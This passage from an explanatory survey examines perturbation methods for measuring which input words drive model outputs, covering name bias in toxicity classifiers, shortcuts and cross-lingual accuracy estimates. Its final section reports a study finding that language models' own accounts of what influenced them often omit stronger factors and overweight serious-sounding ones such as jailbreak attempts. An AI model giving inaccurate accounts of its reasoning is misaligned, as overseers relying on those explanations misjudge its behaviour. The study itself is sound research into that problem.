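The true disagreement is probably well below these figures, because a model consistently gets many questions right and others wrong. But every ZIP score in the table is lower than the figure beside it, so random variation could in principle produce the whole pattern.

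Llama 2's highest scores for the "deep breath" prompt were 26.19 on AQUA-RAT, 61.94 on GSM8K and 81.61 on BIG-bench, the reverse of GPT-4o mini's order. On BIG-bench, "take", "breath" and "step-by-step" all scored between 80 and 82. The BIG-bench question that Gohari Sadr and colleagues print has five options, so two random guesses would differ 80% of the time. Scores this high and this close together suggest that almost any edit made Llama 2's answers unpredictable, so they are weak evidence of each word's importance.

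GPT-4o mini already scored close to the maximum on two of the three datasets. Repeating the study with a current model would require harder questions, because the model would make so few mistakes on these two datasets that hardly any edit could change its answers.

### Names

Perturbation can also show whether a model reacts to words it should ignore. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) tested people's names on two classifiers of the time. One scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the other sentiment from −1 to 1. The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69.

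They took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Every comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with each name on a list of controversial people in turn. Starting from pronouns keeps the sample from reflecting what people usually write about one person. Every name also appears in every comment, so the names don't differ in how often they occur in the sample.

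If $f(x)$ is the score of comment $x$ and $f(x_n)$ its score with name $n$ in place of the pronoun, the measures are

$$\mathrm{ScoreSens}(n)=E_x\left[f(x_n)-f(x)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{ScoreDev}=E_x\left[\mathrm{SD}_n\,f(x_n)\right],\qquad \mathrm{ScoreRange}=E_x\left[\max_n f(x_n)-\min_n f(x_n)\right]$$

where $E_x$ is the average over comments and $\mathrm{SD}_n$ the standard deviation over names. ScoreSens gives each name its own score, so it can rank the names. The other two describe the model as a whole.

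| Measure | Toxicity model | Sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreDev | 0.022 to 0.025 | 0.070 to 0.083 |
| ScoreRange | 0.103 to 0.118 | 0.360 to 0.420 |

The ranges cover the four sources, and comments about public figures had the highest values for both models. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe the sentiment model as much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model. Part of the difference arises because the sentiment model's scale is twice as long. Halving its figures gives a ScoreRange of 0.18 to 0.21, which is still clearly above the toxicity model's. ScoreRange also tends to rise with the number of names on the list, so it can't be compared across studies that use lists of different lengths.

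On Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The names of politicians and actors tended to have higher scores than those of musicians and athletes. These shifts are small, but they can matter for comments near a moderation system's threshold.

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured this by comparing the set of comments labelled toxic before and after each swap. LabelDist is the Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is the fraction of comments in either set that are not in both. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on the threshold. They read this as roughly 10% to 40% of toxic comments changing their label, but the Jaccard distance also counts comments that become toxic. If the number of toxic comments stays the same, 25% of them lose the label at a distance of 0.40 and about 5% at 0.10, and an equal number of other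 comments gain it.

The names changed the score less in comments that were already very toxic (a correlation of −0.48), probably because strong language makes the toxicity clear. However, LabelDist stayed high even at high thresholds.

Some sensitivity to names is appropriate. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores. The averages they take over many comments are therefore better evidence of bias than any single sentence.

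Rauba and colleagues give a similar example for generated text, using DBSA to analyze a language model's answers to two requests for legal advice. The answers depended most on the alleged crime in one request and on the person's name in the other, though the name had no bearing on the legal question. This is a good reason to investigate, but a single request is weak evidence of a general bias. A name also has no true synonym, which may raise its score. Swapping many names across many requests, as in the 2019 study, would show whether the model treats some people differently.

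In another example from Rauba and colleagues, a model reviewed a contract for AI software. Its answers were sensitive to "agreement" and "California" but not to "product" or "governed". They say this validates the model's behaviour, but that goes too far, since a model can respond to the expected words and still give bad advice.

### Shortcuts in classifiers

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on something that correlated with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The BERT spam filter that Mor and colleagues studied seems to do this, since "Christmas" was among its top ten words for spam. Many genuine buyers give toys as Christmas presents, so the filter may be rejecting honest reviews.

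The ranking alone can't confirm this, because even a word with no effect can count as an anchor in a review that is obviously spam. A developer could check by adding "I bought this for Christmas" to genuine reviews and "I bought this for a birthday" to copies of the same reviews. If the filter flags more of the Christmas versions, the word "Christmas" itself is affecting the filter's decisions.

Even then, the developer has to decide whether the behaviour is a mistake. If spammers really are more active before Christmas, the word carries some information, although it shouldn't outweigh the rest of the review. Film ratings such as "4/10", which Ebert and colleagues isolated, are a milder case because they usually indicate the right sentiment.

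### Estimating accuracy without labels

Pandey and colleagues propose using word scores to estimate how accurate a classifier is in a language for which nobody has labelled test data. They score the words of each language with SMAB and sort the scores into ten bins, which shows what share of the vocabulary has low, medium or high sensitivity. They then measure how far this distribution is from the English one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

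$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the shares of words in bin $i$ for the two languages. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. To take a simplified case with two bins, suppose 10% of English words and 30% of Greek words have high scores. With Greek as $P$, the divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.9)+0.3\ln(0.3/0.1)=0.15$.

Multilingual BERT tended to detect hate speech less accurately in languages whose distributions differed more from the English one. Across eight languages, the correlation between accuracy and divergence from English was −0.75 (p = 0.03). For mDeBERTa, a later multilingual model, the correlation was −0.91 (p = 0.03) on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

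With so few languages, both correlations are very uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.95 to −0.10. Judging by its p-value, the second appears to rest on five languages, and its interval runs from −0.99 to −0.14. Pandey and colleagues describe these as five languages compared with English, but elsewhere they list only five in total, including English. If English was one of the five points, its divergence from itself was zero by definition. Since multilingual models are usually most accurate in English, that point would have strengthened the correlation.

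Another weakness of the hate-speech result is that the datasets come from different sources, so they differ in size and subject as well as language. SMAB's scores may also favour words that occur in many sentences, so a larger dataset could produce a different distribution even if the classifier behaved the same way. The second test controls better for these differences because its texts are translations of the same sentences.

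Neither test predicts accuracy for a language the researchers held back. A company that wants to know whether its filter works in Turkish needs such a prediction, with a margin of error. For now, a large divergence is at most a reason to collect labelled Turkish examples.

### Models' own accounts of what mattered

Asking a model which parts of its input mattered would be far less work than editing them one by one. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers are reliable. They used Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. They count each GPT-5.4 setting as a separate model, so they report eight models rather than five.

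In one task, the model read a profile of an invented client with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards (a jailbreak). Each task had 100 cases, and in each case the model named, in order, the three factors that had influenced it most. The factors were fields and passages rather than single words, but the test works the same way.

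Pawar and colleagues then measured each factor's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of three trials in which the output changed when they edited only that factor, much like a leave-one-out score. Sufficiency is the share in which the output stayed the same when they kept that factor and hid or removed the others, which resembles the precision of an anchor.

| | Advisor choice | Risk rating |
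|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Stronger factor left out (necessity) | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Stronger factor left out (sufficiency) | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Each correlation is an average of Spearman correlations computed over only three factors. The last two rows show how often an unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones.

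The models' accounts therefore contain real information, but not enough to replace measurement. Three fields drawn at random from 18 have one chance in 816 of being the top three, so guessing would leave out a stronger field almost every time, compared with 58% of the time for the models. The lower rates for risk ratings are weaker evidence, because guessing would also produce low rates there. If a prompt has only three risky passages and the model names them all, it cannot omit a stronger one. If a prompt has four, a random choice of three would omit a stronger one at most 75% of the time. If half the prompts had four passages and the rest had three, guessing would give a rate of about 38% before allowing for ties, which is not far above the models' 25.8% for necessity.

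The models' explanations also tended to include factors that sound serious. Jailbreak attempts appeared most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had larger effects on the rating. Someone who monitors a system through its explanations could misjudge what affects its output.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its factors. In the advisor task, the share of answers that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The correlation between the order of the named factors and their necessity improved less steadily, rising from 0.194 to 0.452 at the medium setting and then falling to 0.353.

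These results also depend on the kind of edit. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, the first, second and third factors the models named had nearly equal necessity (0.311, 0.331 and 0.307). When they replaced it with a passage of a contrasting kind, the first factor's necessity was 0.706. This partly supports the models' accounts, because the models had named kinds of risk rather than particular wordings.

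Training a model on the measured effects of changes to its input may help it explain its own behavior. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, removed parts of a model's input, such as a hint that the answer to a question is B, and recorded whether and how the model's answer changed. They then trained an "explainer" model to predict these results from the original input. A copy of the model under study generally predicted them better than a different model did, even when the different model was more capable.

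They interpret this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. Similarity between the explainer and the model it explains may account for at least some of the result. In a related test, explainers had to describe what certain internal signals in Llama 3.1 8B represent. A copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, but the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. Qwen3 8B, from another family, scored 70.3.

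A trained explainer could rank words with fewer edits by predicting most of the effects instead of measuring them. It would still need thousands of real edits to learn from, and it would reproduce their faults, such as high scores for words whose deletion merely breaks the grammar.
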